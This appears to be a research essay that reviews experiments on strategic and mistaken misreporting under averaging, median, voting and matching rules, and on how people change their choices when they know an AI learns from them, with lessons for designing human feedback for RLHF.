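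Evidence that people report extreme preferences in practice is mixed. Renault and Trannoy point to a French training tax that firms had to pay but could direct to schools and training programmes of their choice. This works like a weighted average of the firms' choices, and small firms in particular usually gave everything to one institution. A strategic firm would do this, but so would a firm that wanted to save paperwork. Renault and Trannoy also describe an experiment by Marchese and Montefiori in which people didn't strongly misrepresent their preferences, and the average fell between the sincere result and the strategic one.

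### Dividing 100 points

A developer might ask people to divide 100 points among accuracy, warmth and brevity to show how much each should count. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, tested a very similar task. In groups of five, 120 participants divided 100 units of money among three public projects. Each person had an ideal division and earned more the closer the result came to it. They voted for five rounds knowing only their own ideal, then for three rounds knowing everyone's.

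Half of the groups used the average, and the others used the median for each project. Three medians don't always add up to 100, so the experimenters scaled them to that total.

| | Average | Scaled median |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere reports | 6% | 19% |
| Results that matched what sincere reports would have produced | 0% | 14% |
| Average payoff per round, in points | 33.3 | 39.3 |

Under the averaging rule, people quickly learned to exaggerate. In the first round without information about the others, 21% of reports were sincere, and by the fifth, 2% were. These two figures exclude one position in which sincerity was the predicted strategy. About 36% of all reports exactly matched the predicted strategy, which usually meant giving all 100 units to one project. Nearly half came within 10% of it.

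People did worse when the strategy was less obvious. In one set of preferences, two of the five people had to put everything on a project other than their favourite to match the prediction. Only 11% of reports there matched it, although 28% were the best response to the previous round. This agrees with Blais and colleagues' finding that people use strategies they can see easily.

The results for the median fit the theory less well. For 18 of the 20 combinations of person and preferences, sincerity was part of the predicted strategy, yet 81% of reports were insincere. The strict definition of sincerity explains part of this, since someone who wants 20, 20 and 60 but reports 20, 25 and 55 counts as insincere. Reports were significantly closer to people's true wishes under the median than under the average.

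About 43% of reports were false but, if the others had been sincere, would have earned the person as much as any other report, just as Ines's exaggeration made no difference to the median. Another 38% were false and would have earned less than the best available report. Some participants wrote that they had "tried to irritate the others" when nobody knew anyone else's preferences.

In the rounds with full information, participants whose report could decide the result were sincere 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the rest. In a large feedback programme, almost nobody's report decides the median, so many people might answer carelessly. One careless answer does no harm, but many in the same direction could move the median. In the laboratory, only 14% of results matched the one that sincere reports would have produced.

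Scaling the medians also gave participants a few opportunities to gain by misreporting. One participant wanted to divide the money 20, 20 and 60. If everyone reported sincerely, the medians were 10, 10 and 60, which scaling turned into 12.5, 12.5 and 75. By reporting 35, 35 and 30, she could change the medians to 10, 10 and 30, which scaling turned into 20, 20 and 60. No participant in that position found such a report. Puppe and Rollmann note that an earlier experiment by Block found similar behaviour with a single number and an ordinary median, so scaling isn't the main reason for the false reports.

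The median method for RLHF estimates people's weights from their clicks instead of asking for them, so these rates don't apply to it directly. But they show that a developer can't predict how many people will be honest from a proof that honesty is the best policy. The median's higher payoffs are more encouraging, since they arose even though most reports were false.

The advantage also depends on what people want. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) considers labelers who each want the system to select their own report. Under a median rule, they do best by reporting the answer they expect to be the median, and all reports converge on one point. An annotator who gains status or pay when her score matches the official one could have this motive.

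### Star ratings and scores for answers

Rating an answer from 1 to 5 creates the same incentive as the financial-aid example if the developer averages the scores. Garcin and colleagues (2009), in *Aggregating Reputation Feedback*, describe a product with five ratings that average 4. A reviewer who thinks it deserves 3 can bring the average down to 3.83 by rating it 3, or to 3.5 by rating it 1.

Garcin and colleagues also used reviews from a travel site to measure how easily false ratings could change a hotel's rank. In New York, it took an average of 8 added top ratings when the site ranked hotels by their mean score, and 23 when it used the median. In Las Vegas, the averages were 5 and 41. These figures don't show how many reviewers try to manipulate rankings. The researchers suspect that exaggeration causes much of the bias in online reviews, and suggest that a median would produce more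 honest ratings if reviewers understood it. They call for a study of real users to test this. Puppe and Rollmann's results suggest that the improvement could be modest.

An extreme score isn't necessarily strategic. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) discusses two common habits in human ratings of AI outputs. Some raters are more severe than others, and some keep to the middle of the scale. A statistical model can estimate these habits and separate them from the quality of the answers. That should correct for someone who marks everything low, but probably not for someone who gives low marks only to answers that omit the Pell Grant.

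A developer who shows annotators the current score may get more imitation than strategic exaggeration. The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias* describes a randomised experiment on a social news site in which an artificial positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. Users did correct scores that the researchers had lowered, but if they were simply trying to pull the average toward their own opinion, they should have corrected the raised scores too.

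### When nobody explains the rule

Participants in these voting experiments knew how the organisers would count their answers, but an annotator like Katya may not know whether the developer averages her ratings, takes the majority answer or discards unusual answers. The experiments don't show how people behave when they don't know the counting rule.

She might assume that the developer uses an average. Paderborn University's *Forscherteam der Universität Paderborn LMU München veröffentlicht Studie zu Aggregationsverhalten von Kundenbewertungen* reports an experiment on how customers combine star ratings when they rank products. None of the customers used the median. Most behaved as if they were taking the average, but more than 40% consistently did something else. Many of those sorted ratings into good and bad and paid little attention to three-star ratings, while others looked mainly at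 the bad ones.

If annotators imagine the developer's rule in the same way, those who assume it averages ratings will see a reason to exaggerate, and those who assume it only separates good from bad will see no point in changing a 4 to a 5. Few will expect a median, so few will answer honestly for that reason. A developer who uses a median without saying so still limits the effect of extreme answers, but can't expect more truthful ones.

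## Skill, confusion and misreports that gain nothing

An annotator who knows how the developer counts answers and how everyone else will answer may still misreport in a way that doesn't help them. In one laboratory vote, participants saw every other ballot before ranking the options, and an honest ranking would have given them the best result. Between 45% and 78% of them still ranked the options falsely, depending on the counting rule. In medical and university matching, where misreporting never helps, researchers have found that roughly a fifth of the people they could check misreported their preferences. Mistakes like these can look the same in the data as strategic misreports.

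### What a successful lie requires

To gain from a misreport, a person has to predict the other answers, find a lie that helps, and picture the cases in which her own answer would change the result. The last step is hard because those cases may be very unlikely and look nothing like the expected result.

Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, give the example of Colne Valley, a British constituency where the Conservatives won in 2010 and Labour finished narrowly behind the Liberal Democrats. A Labour supporter's vote there can change the result only if two parties are tied or nearly tied for first place. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a tie is 4 in 100,000 between the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats, 3 in 100,000 between the Conservatives and Labour, and 1 in 100,000 between Labour and the Liberal Democrats.

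If she rates Labour 10, the Liberal Democrats 9 and the Conservatives 0, a Liberal Democrat vote is worth 9 points in each of four cases, or 36 in total, and a Labour vote is worth 10 points in each of three, or 30 in total. She should vote Liberal Democrat. (The tie between Labour and the Liberal Democrats cuts this advantage from 6 to 4.) If she rates the Liberal Democrats only 2, a vote for them is worth 8 in total, and she should stay with Labour. Two voters with these different ratings should therefore vote differently, even though they have the same favourite and the same information.

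Eggers and Vivyan count how often people cast the vote that serves them best, regardless of whether they calculated which vote that was or took a friend's advice.

### Who votes more strategically

Eggers and Vivyan used surveys of 24,923 voters from the British general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015, in which each person rated the parties from 0 to 10. They estimated the chance of each possible tie from the local result and how far forecasts usually miss, then calculated whether each voter could expect to gain by voting for a party other than her favourite.

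An insincere vote could benefit 32% of voters, and 38.7% of those cast the one that served them best. Of the voters with nothing to gain, 3.5% voted insincerely. Eggers and Vivyan call the difference, about 35 percentage points, strategic responsiveness. It is close to Spenkuch's estimate for Germany, although the methods were very different. Overall, 12.5% of all voters could gain from an insincere vote and cast it.

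Responsiveness differed between groups, but not by much:

| Group | Strategic responsiveness, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Under 30 | 28 |
| 30 to 59 | 36 |
| 60 and over | 38 |
| Low income | 33 |
| Middle income | 34 |
| High income | 40 |
| Below A-level (school-leaving exams at 18) | 35 |
| A-level or equivalent | 33 |
| University degree | 37 |
| Men | 34 |
| Women | 36 |
| Prefer Conservatives to Labour | 34 |
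| Prefer Labour to Conservatives | 37 |

The gaps by age and income are the clearest, though the income gap varied between elections. Better information doesn't seem to explain either gap. Voters who correctly predicted the local winner were more responsive, but controlling for this and other signs of knowledge left both gaps unchanged. The age gap shrank when Eggers and Vivyan controlled for whether people thought a vote for a small party was wasted. Younger voters may understand the strategy but reject it, perhaps because they hope to build up a party for later elections. Participants in a feedback programme that retrains its model every few months could reason the same way and keep voting for a losing answer.

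People who use their votes more effectively get more influence over the result. Eggers and Vivyan calculate that young voters waste about 33 more votes per 1,000 than old voters, and poor voters about 23 more than rich voters. The gaps in turnout are far larger, at roughly 340 people per 1,000 between young and old and 140 between poor and rich. If feedback programmes resemble elections in this respect, a developer who worries about hearing too much from the well-off should look at who takes part before looking at who answers strategically.

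That conclusion may not hold for harder strategies. British voters mostly needed to abandon a party that couldn't win, which takes little skill. Groups could differ more where the useful lie is hard to find.

### A voting rule too complex to manipulate

Supporters of instant-runoff voting (the single transferable vote with one winner) often argue that people will vote sincerely under it because strategy is too difficult. Dellis and Kröger (2024) tested this argument in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?* with 104 participants in Quebec City and Montreal.

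Participants each ranked three or four options alongside three computerised voters, under instant-runoff voting in one half of the session and the Borda count in the other. They earned $40 if their favourite won, $30 for their second choice, $20 for their third and $10 for their fourth. They saw the other three ballots first, which the experimenters had chosen so that the participant's ballot always affected the result. They also had to answer every question in a test about the rule correctly before voting, so their only remaining problem was finding the best ballot.

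In one vote, two computerised voters ranked the options b, a, c and a third ranked them c, a, b. Participants preferred a, then b, then c. Under the Borda count, a sincere ballot led to a tie between a and b. Participants could make option a win outright by ranking b last, and 48% did so.

Under instant-runoff voting, participants' best choice was to rank the options honestly. Option a then had a 25% chance of winning and option b a 75% chance, for average earnings of $32.50. Only 25% of participants ranked honestly. Another 57% swapped their top two options, which made b win immediately and cut their expected earnings to $30.

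Dellis and Kröger found this swap throughout the experiment:

| First attempts across six votes | Instant-runoff | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Cast a best possible ballot | 35% | 49% |
| Ranked the options sincerely | 20% | 19% |
| Swapped the top two options | 39% | 28% |

(These categories overlap, since a sincere or swapped ballot was sometimes the best one.)

Even the 35% overstates how much strategy people used under instant-runoff voting. Participants cast the same ballots 34% of the time when those ballots were not the best choice, so nearly all of their success looks like luck. Under the Borda count, they cast such ballots 49% of the time when they were the best choice and 20% of the time when they were not. That is a difference of about 29 points, compared with 1 under instant-runoff voting.

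Complexity therefore prevented successful manipulation, but it didn't make people honest. In the vote where sincerity was best under both rules, 55% were sincere under the Borda count and 22% under instant-runoff voting. Swapping a trailing favourite for a second choice who can win makes sense in an ordinary election, and participants may have carried the habit to a rule where it often fails. Ranking the likely winner first was more understandable for Kube and Puppe's players, since many of them couldn't see how the others would vote.

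When participants immediately repeated the same vote under instant-runoff voting, they changed their ballots 47% of the time, but their average earnings rose by only 11 cents, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. They would have earned slightly more on the second attempt by submitting their Borda ballots instead.

Strategic voting was easier under the Borda count, and it also rewarded skill. Participants with better numeracy found the best ballot more often, and average earnings varied between people about three times as much as under instant-runoff voting. A rule that hardly anyone can manipulate successfully at least gives skilled people less of an advantage.

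Finding the right lie would also take an annotator time. Two participants found a best ballot at the first attempt in all twelve votes, averaging 81 seconds on each Borda ballot and 170 on each instant-runoff ballot. Two people are too few for a precise estimate, but someone who judges hundreds of comparisons a week is unlikely to spend minutes planning each one. If she answers strategically at all, she will probably use a habit like the swap. When that habit doesn't suit the vote, her false answers add support to an option she likes less and gain her nothing.

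### Rules of thumb for approving options

A company that wants to adopt the two or three most popular of several draft principles might let people approve as many as they like. Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristics in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, had 129 students vote this way for hypothetical payoffs. Each student voted last and knew the totals so far.

In one version, two candidates won and ties went to the earlier letter of the alphabet. Candidate E was worth 25 cents to the student, B 10 cents, A 5 cents, and C and D nothing. Before the student voted, C had four votes and the others had three each. If she approved everyone she liked, A, B, C and E tied on four votes, and A and B won the tie-break, earning her 15 cents. If she approved only E, then C and E won and she earned 25 cents. Sixteen of the 66 students in this version (24%) approved only E.

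Across all versions, 24% of ballots were the best available and 12% approved every candidate worth anything to the voter. About 56% fitted a simple rule of thumb, usually approving the top one, two or three candidates. (Again the categories overlap.)

The study classes ballots that leave out a liked candidate as manipulation, and concludes that most people manipulate. Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Voters in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, instead count a ballot as sincere if the voter also approves every candidate she prefers to any she has approved. In their online experiment with 104 paid participants, about 78% of ballots were sincere in this sense. The change in definition probably explains the different results better than a rise in honesty within a year. The later definition measures misreports better, since a short list of approvals needn't contain anything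 false.

Most of the online ballots were not carefully strategic either. A model in which everyone casts the best possible ballot predicted only 25% of ballots when there was one winner, 20% when there were two and 14% when there were three. With three seats to fill, voters approved exactly three candidates on 62% of ballots, although approving two was always better for the voter. People seem to have taken the number of seats as a hint about how many candidates to approve. A company could therefore get more approvals by announcing that it will adopt three principles instead of one, even if nobody likes the principles more.

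### Medical students who lie when honesty pays

A rule that makes strategy unnecessary ought to help people who find it this difficult. The best-studied example assigns American medical graduates to residencies, the hospital posts in which they complete their training. Graduates rank the programmes and the programmes rank the graduates. A computer first considers each graduate for her first choice. That programme provisionally keeps her if she is among the applicants it ranked highest and has room for. If it turns her away, the computer tries her next choice, where she has the same chance as if she had listed it first.

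This method is called deferred acceptance, and it is strategyproof for the graduates. Putting a long shot first costs a graduate nothing, while moving a safer programme up can only make her miss a better one. (The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't forbid this, because each graduate cares only about her own place. People who share one AI model all get the same result.)

Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, tested whether graduates understand this. They recruited 1,714 students from 25 medical schools shortly after the deadline for the real match. Each student ranked five imaginary programmes that paid gift cards worth $50, $25, $15, $10 and $7.50. The students knew that the experiment used the real match's standard algorithm. Everyone had some chance at every programme, so ranking programmes out of order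 or leaving any out reduced a student's expected payment.

Even so, 23.3% submitted such a list. Most reordered the programmes, and the others left some out or did both. These students earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the rest, although part of the difference arose because students in weak positions both earned less and misreported more.

Rees-Jones and Skowronek assigned those positions at random by giving each student an imaginary test score. The misreporting rate was 28.6% in the second-lowest tenth of scores and 14.0% in the second-highest. Students who did worse on a reasoning test also misreported more, but the random scores show that a weak position leads people to misreport regardless of their ability.

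The most likely explanation is that students try to improve their chances by ranking programmes they think will take them. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues surveyed third-year students at one medical school for *Misunderstanding the Match* (2020), and 63% said that how competitive they thought they were would have at least a moderate influence on their list. Some economists have suggested that people misreport because they enjoy getting something they ranked highly and dislike being disappointed. Before participants made their lists, Rees-Jones and Skowronek asked half of them where they expected to match, to bring such feelings to mind, but this made no difference. Distrust of the organisers can't explain much either, because 97% trusted them to run the real match honestly.

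### Applicants who turn down free money

Gift cards are a small prize, so people might be more careful when their careers depend on their rankings. In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer studied real applications to Israeli graduate programmes in psychology, which adopted deferred acceptance in 2014. Some programmes offered the same place with or without funding, and applicants ranked the two versions separately. The funding was prestigious and came without conditions, so almost nobody should prefer the place without it.

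Hassidim and colleagues found 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 with an unfunded place at a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 of them, or 19.5%, the applicant ranked the unfunded version higher or left the funded one out. The organisers had told applicants in many ways that honesty was the best strategy. Applicants whom no programme would accept were twice as likely as the others to make this mistake. Many applicants probably feared that asking for money would hurt their chances of admission, though the lists alone can't confirm this.

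The 19.5% covers only this mistake, and only among lists in which it could appear. It excludes every other kind of false ranking, such as putting a second-choice programme first. Among all lists, the rate of this mistake was slightly over 7%.

Surveys give lower figures for deliberate strategy. In *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Rees-Jones asked graduating students at 23 American medical schools about the lists they had submitted. Of these students, 17% said their list wasn't truthful, but only 5% gave a strategic reason. Most of the others cited reasons such as family or location. A graduate who ranks a famous hospital lower because her husband works in another city has arguably reported her true preference, so the 17% may include some honest lists. The 5% is probably too low, though. Hassidim and colleagues compared survey answers with submitted lists in Israel and found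 that surveys understate misreporting.

### How much explanation helps

Better explanations might reduce these mistakes, but the residency experiment only compared students who had already taken advice with those who had not. About 41% of the sample had taken advice from the match's official website, and they were 12 percentage points more likely to be truthful. This implies that roughly 16% of them misreported, compared with 28% of the rest. Some of the difference may be because careful students read official websites, but it only fell to 10 points when Rees-Jones and Skowronek controlled for test performance and other traits.

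After the same adjustment, advice from other students didn't help. Many of the tips participants described were wrong. A developer who uses a strategyproof method should therefore explain directly to participants that they can't gain by misreporting, rather than leave them to learn this from each other. The Israeli organisers explained this and still received many false lists, so some mistakes will probably persist even after a good explanation.

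A rate of 20% shouldn't be applied directly to feedback on an AI model, because applicants worry that a particular programme will reject them, and few people feel that way when comparing two chatbot answers. But applicants also had far more at stake, far more time and better instructions than most annotators get. If many of them misunderstood a strategyproof rule, people who rate answers under the median method for RLHF are unlikely to work out for themselves that exaggeration is pointless.

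### Telling mistakes from strategy

None of the medical students could have gained by misreporting, so their false lists belong in neither the conditional nor the overall rate. Many of them were apparently trying to be strategic, unlike careless annotators and the committee members who misreported without knowing anything about the other members. Asking people about their motives would therefore not be enough to identify which misreports benefit them.

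A comparison group can also mislead. Election researchers look for strategic voting by comparing supporters of losing and winning candidates. A similar comparison of medical students with low and high scores would show about 15 percentage points of apparent strategy under a rule where no strategy works. People in weak positions seem to misreport more whether or not it helps them. This matters less in ordinary elections, where abandoning a hopeless candidate often does help.

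A better test keeps a person's position the same and changes only whether lying would work. Dellis and Kröger came close to this by checking how often participants cast the same ballots when those ballots were no longer the best choice. After this check, most of the apparent strategy under instant-runoff voting disappeared.

Mistakes like these could distort a shared model in a particular direction. Suppose the college-admissions company asks students to rank possible improvements to its assistant, under a rule that makes an honest ranking each student's best choice. A student who most wants a full explanation of the Pell Grant, but expects the majority to reject it, might put something more popular first, much as the Israeli applicants turned down funding. The company would then underestimate how many students need the explanation. It would have to correct for this even though no student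 could gain by misreporting.

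## What people do when told their choices train an AI

People choose differently when they know an AI will learn from their choices. In bargaining experiments, people who thought they were training an AI gave up money to reject unfair offers that others accepted. In another experiment, students who were an algorithm's only trainers chose selfishly in 66% of conflicts of interest, while students who shared the training with 99 others did so in 80%. These experiments come closer to AI feedback than elections do, but most of the changes in behavior don't look like lies told for personal gain. Many participants may have been showing the AI how they wanted it to behave.

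### Rejecting unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people reject more offers when an AI is learning from their choices. In the first experiment, 213 people each responded online to 24 offers for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted those of $1 to $3 as unfair. Before the experiment started, the researchers told 110 of the participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a second session. A webcam icon and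 the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them of this in every round. The other 103, the control group, were told nothing about training.

Participants gave up little by rejecting unfair offers. The computer picked one of the 24 rounds and paid each participant 5% of what she had earned in it, so even someone who rejected all twelve unfair offers would lose about 5 cents on average. The second session would pay 15%, so a participant whose rejections taught the AI to offer her $5 each time instead of $2 would earn another 45 cents there.

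People who were training the AI accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group and about as many fair ones. This could have been an investment in the second session, so Treiman and colleagues recruited 339 people for another experiment and added a third group. Its members learned that their choices would train an AI that only other participants would face. The published test statistics imply these effects:

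| Group | Drop in acceptance of unfair offers, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| First experiment, AI they would face themselves | 0.36 |
| Second experiment, AI they would face themselves | 0.62 |
| Second experiment, AI only others would face | 0.69 |

A standard deviation here measures how much people in the same group differed from one another. If acceptance rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen trainer would reject more unfair offers than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 60% of the time in the first experiment and about two thirds of the time in the second. If the training instructions had no effect, the figure would be 50%. The instructions therefore changed people's behaviour noticeably, but the two groups still overlapped a lot.

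The second experiment found no detectable difference between what participants gave up to train an AI for strangers and what they gave up to train one for themselves. A plan to earn more later doesn't easily explain this. Treiman and colleagues mention that one selfish explanation remains possible, which is that people hoped others would train a fair AI for them in return.

The instructions also didn't specify how the AI would learn. If it was built to earn as much as possible, it would learn from rejections that low offers fail, but an AI built to learn something else might have learned something different. Participants had to guess, as Katya would if she wanted to influence the chatbot she was rating.

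### Being watched, and what happened afterwards

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments with the same game. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each had roughly 200 to 300 participants. In all five, people changed their behaviour to train a fairer AI, whether or not they could benefit from it themselves. (Two of the five appear to have the same designs as the 2023 experiments, so the two papers may partly describe the same data.)

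People tend to behave better when they feel watched, and a webcam icon on the trainers' screens might have had that effect. *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* (2024), a St. Louis Post-Dispatch article that Government Technology republished, reports that trainers still gave up money to make the AI fairer when the researchers removed the icon, so the icon wasn't the main cause. But the trainers still knew that researchers were recording their choices, and some may have wanted to look fair or guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

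Two or three days later, participants came back and played again. This time the researchers told them that their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session kept playing the same way, although that session had taken only about five minutes. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit.

People still rejected unfair offers in the second session, when there was no AI to teach, which also raises doubts about why they changed in the first place. The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives, and Wouter Kool told Washington University that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". In his view, the experiment may just have brought out their ordinary dislike of unfair offers.

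To find out whether annotators answer differently because they are training a model, a developer should ideally compare them with people who never trained it. Comparing the annotators' feedback with how they use the finished chatbot may miss part of the effect. If training the model changes their habits, it will also have changed how they use the chatbot.

### A chance to profit that people turned down

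In the first experiments, rejecting unfair offers was fair and could also help participants earn more in the second session. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) separated these two reasons by changing what the AI learned. In three new experiments, participants trained an AI to respond to offers. In a later session, they or other participants would make offers to it.

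Suppose a participant receives an offer of $2 out of $10. If she accepts, she gets $2 now and trains the AI to accept low offers, which would let her keep $8 when she makes the offers later. If she rejects, she gives up the $2 and trains the AI to turn down her own low offers. Someone training the AI for profit should therefore accept, even if unfair offers annoy her.

Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation. Together with the earlier experiments, this result suggests that few participants were trying to profit from the AI. Anyone trying to profit should have rejected unfair offers when training an AI that would make them offers, and accepted unfair offers when training one that would receive their offers.

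People may behave differently, however, when the stakes are higher. Rejecting an unfair offer in anger cost participants only a few cents, and Treiman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted unfair offers more often when more money was involved. A stakeholder whose income depends on how a model treats her profession might think about her answers more carefully. All of these experiments also come from one research group and use one game, in which almost everybody recognises the fair answer.

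### Whether teaching fairness is a false report

A participant who rejects a $3 offer while training an AI might have accepted it if no AI had been learning. The rejection is therefore misleading if a developer wants to know what people accept in ordinary bargaining, but it is a sincere answer about how people think an AI should divide money. The participant gave up $3 by rejecting the offer, which makes the answer more believable than a survey response.

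The same ambiguity would arise at the college-admissions company. A well-off customer normally prefers an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant, because it saves him a few seconds of reading. Once he learns that his clicks train the assistant for every student, he may click the answer that explains the grant. The company receives the same record either way, but the click misreports his preference if the form asks which answer is more helpful to him and is accurate if it asks which answer the assistant should give.

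His change of mind would help the students whom the majority's sincere clicks had hurt. A company should say whether it wants to know what each customer finds useful or wants customers to answer on behalf of other people, since some will answer for others unless told not to. Clearer wording could prevent many such misleading answers, but it wouldn't stop people willing to lie for personal gain.

People who mean well can also train a worse model. Lauren Treiman gave the St. Louis Post-Dispatch the example of people who drive extra carefully because a self-driving car is learning from them. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that has learned only perfect driving might be more dangerous.

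People also disagree about what is fair. Treiman and colleagues give the example of donated kidneys, which some people would give first to those who have waited longest and others to the young or the most urgent cases. An annotator who favours the young might teach an AI that rule as sincerely as the participants taught equal splits. People also deliberately teach AI systems with worse aims. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages.

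### Sharing the training with other people

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) varied how much one person's choices counted, which the ultimatum experiments didn't do. The participants were students in Frankfurt, who took part online. Each student first earned points in a tedious task. The researchers then paired the students and made one member of each pair the dictator, who chose 30 times between two ways of dividing points. Option X always gave the dictator at least as many points as option Y, and in many of the choices it gave the other student, the receiver, fewer points than Y did.

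An algorithm then made a 31st choice by predicting what the dictator would have done, using the choices on which it had been trained. The students received the points from this choice and from one of the first 30, picked at random, so the algorithm determined about as much of their earnings as the dictator did. Dictators knew this before they began. The groups differed in who trained the algorithm and whose earnings it affected:

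| Who trained the algorithm | Whose earnings it affected | Dictators | Selfish choices, all 30 | Selfish choices where interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator alone | Her own pair | 34 | 70% | 66% |
| The dictator and one other | Both dictators' pairs | 34 | 77% | 80% |
| The dictator and 99 others | Her own pair | 29 | 79% | 80% |
| The dictator alone | A pair of strangers | 30 | 71% | 69% |

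The last column is more informative because it leaves out choices in which nobody had to give anything up for the other person. In that column, people in the "one dictator among 100" group chose selfishly about 14 percentage points more often than sole trainers. Because each group was small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 26 points.

Klockmann and colleagues also estimated how much weight dictators gave the receiver, using a simple formula:

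value of a split = (1 − w) × dictator's points + w × receiver's points

Here w is the weight the dictator puts on the receiver's points, which could differ depending on whether the dictator was ahead or behind. When dictators were ahead, the weight was about 0.39 for sole trainers and 0.25 for those who were one of 100. Suppose option X gives the dictator 800 points and the receiver 200, while option Y gives each of them 600. With a weight of 0.39, X is worth 566 to the dictator, less than the 600 from Y, so she chooses Y. With a weight of 0.25, X is worth 650, so she chooses X.

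The group that trained an algorithm for strangers helps explain the difference. A dictator who was one of 100 trainers had hardly any responsibility for the algorithm's choice and hardly any influence on her own future earnings. Dictators who trained an algorithm for strangers also had no influence on their own future earnings, but they were fully responsible for what the algorithm did. They behaved much like the other sole trainers. They chose selfishly about 12 percentage points less often than dictators in the group with 100 trainers, a difference that is probably not due to chance, though the evidence is borderline.

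Klockmann and colleagues conclude that people behaved more selfishly because they felt less responsible, and that the change in their own incentives mattered little. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval keep this explanation in the journal version, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (2025). Because the groups were small, the true rate among dictators who trained for strangers could have been anywhere from 10 points lower to 15 points higher than among those who trained for themselves, so incentives may still have played some part.

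Going from one trainer to two raised selfish choices by 14 points, but going from two to 100 added almost nothing. One person's influence on a model shrinks gradually as the pool of trainers grows, but these dictators seem to have cared mainly about whether they alone were responsible. If so, an annotator in a pool of 50 may feel no more responsible than one in a pool of 5,000.

This pattern needs a larger test. Of the 61 dictators in the two-trainer version, the comparison uses the 34 who took part in the same period as the other groups. The algorithm in this version also decided for two pairs, so these dictators differed from sole trainers in more than their share of the training. The differences from sole trainers also became statistically weaker when Klockmann and colleagues controlled for age, gender and field of study.

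Dictators in every group except the first also guessed what the algorithm would choose in three further situations. Those who expected more selfish choices made more themselves. Each additional selfish guess was associated with a rate of selfish choices about 14 percentage points higher among dictators who trained for strangers, 8 points higher among those who shared the training with one other, and 5 points higher among those who were one of 100. The link in this last group could be due to chance. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that people who are responsible for the result use others' selfishness as an excuse, which people who share responsibility with many others don't need. The causation could also run the other way, since selfish people may expect others to be like them, and the difference between the 14-point and 5-point associations could be due to chance.

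### Did the crowd make people less honest?

The experiment can't show which dictators revealed their true preferences, because all of them trained an algorithm and no group made the same choices without an AI. The students in the crowd may have chosen as they would in daily life, and the sole trainers may have been generous to set an example. In that case, pooling many people's choices gives a more accurate picture of ordinary behaviour. But the crowd may instead have given people an excuse to be more selfish than usual, which would make the pooled data less accurate.

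There is little sign of strategic misreporting in either case. A dictator who took option X got more points immediately, whatever the algorithm learned from it. The difference of 14 percentage points is a share of choices, so it could mean that one person in seven switched from always generous to always selfish, or that everyone switched on one choice in seven.

An annotator doesn't lose money by choosing one chatbot answer over another, so she can't be selfish in quite the same way, but she can save time. If she feels that her clicks hardly matter, she may skim two long answers about financial aid and click the one that looks tidier. I therefore expect this feeling to increase careless choices more than strategic ones.

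People should also be less willing to sacrifice something to give a false answer when that answer has little influence on the model. A participant in a dictator game who wants to teach an algorithm generosity has to give up points, and doing so has less effect when 99 other people are also teaching it. Having little influence should matter less for an annotator's false click, which requires about as little sacrifice as a German voter's switch to a second choice.

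### Telling trainers that others will be affected

If people feel less responsible in a crowd, a developer might remind them that their answers affect others. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, tested a reminder of this kind with the same 30 choices and 161 dictators. The first row below shows the same 34 sole trainers as before:

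| What the dictator knew | Selfish choices, all 30 | Selfish choices where interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Her choices train an algorithm for her own pair | 70% | 66% |
| They also help train an algorithm for a later pair | 71% | 68% |
| She also earns half of what the algorithm gives the later dictator | 73% | 73% |
| As above, but with a 50% chance of getting half of the later receiver's points instead | 59% | 48% |
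| No later pair, but a 50% chance that she and her receiver swap what the algorithm gives them | 64% | 58% |

Dictators' generosity did not detectably change when they were told that their choices would affect later participants, or when they were given a share of the later dictator's earnings. They became much more generous only when they might end up with the later receiver's share.

Some of this was self-interest, since a dictator who may receive the receiver's points has a reason to care about them. But Klockmann and colleagues calculated that a dictator in the fourth row who cared only about money would have chosen option X in 80% of the 30 choices, because about 90% of a dictator's expected earnings still depended on the dictator's points. Dictators in that row actually chose it 59% of the time. They also took about 14 seconds per choice, compared with 10 seconds in the third row, which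 suggests that they were thinking harder.

Klockmann and colleagues compare this with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. The uncertainty may have led dictators to look at the choice from the receiver's side. After the researchers corrected for having run many tests, the difference between the third and fourth rows remained clear, but the difference between the fourth and fifth became doubtful. It is therefore less certain that the effect on a later pair mattered beyond the risk of a swap.

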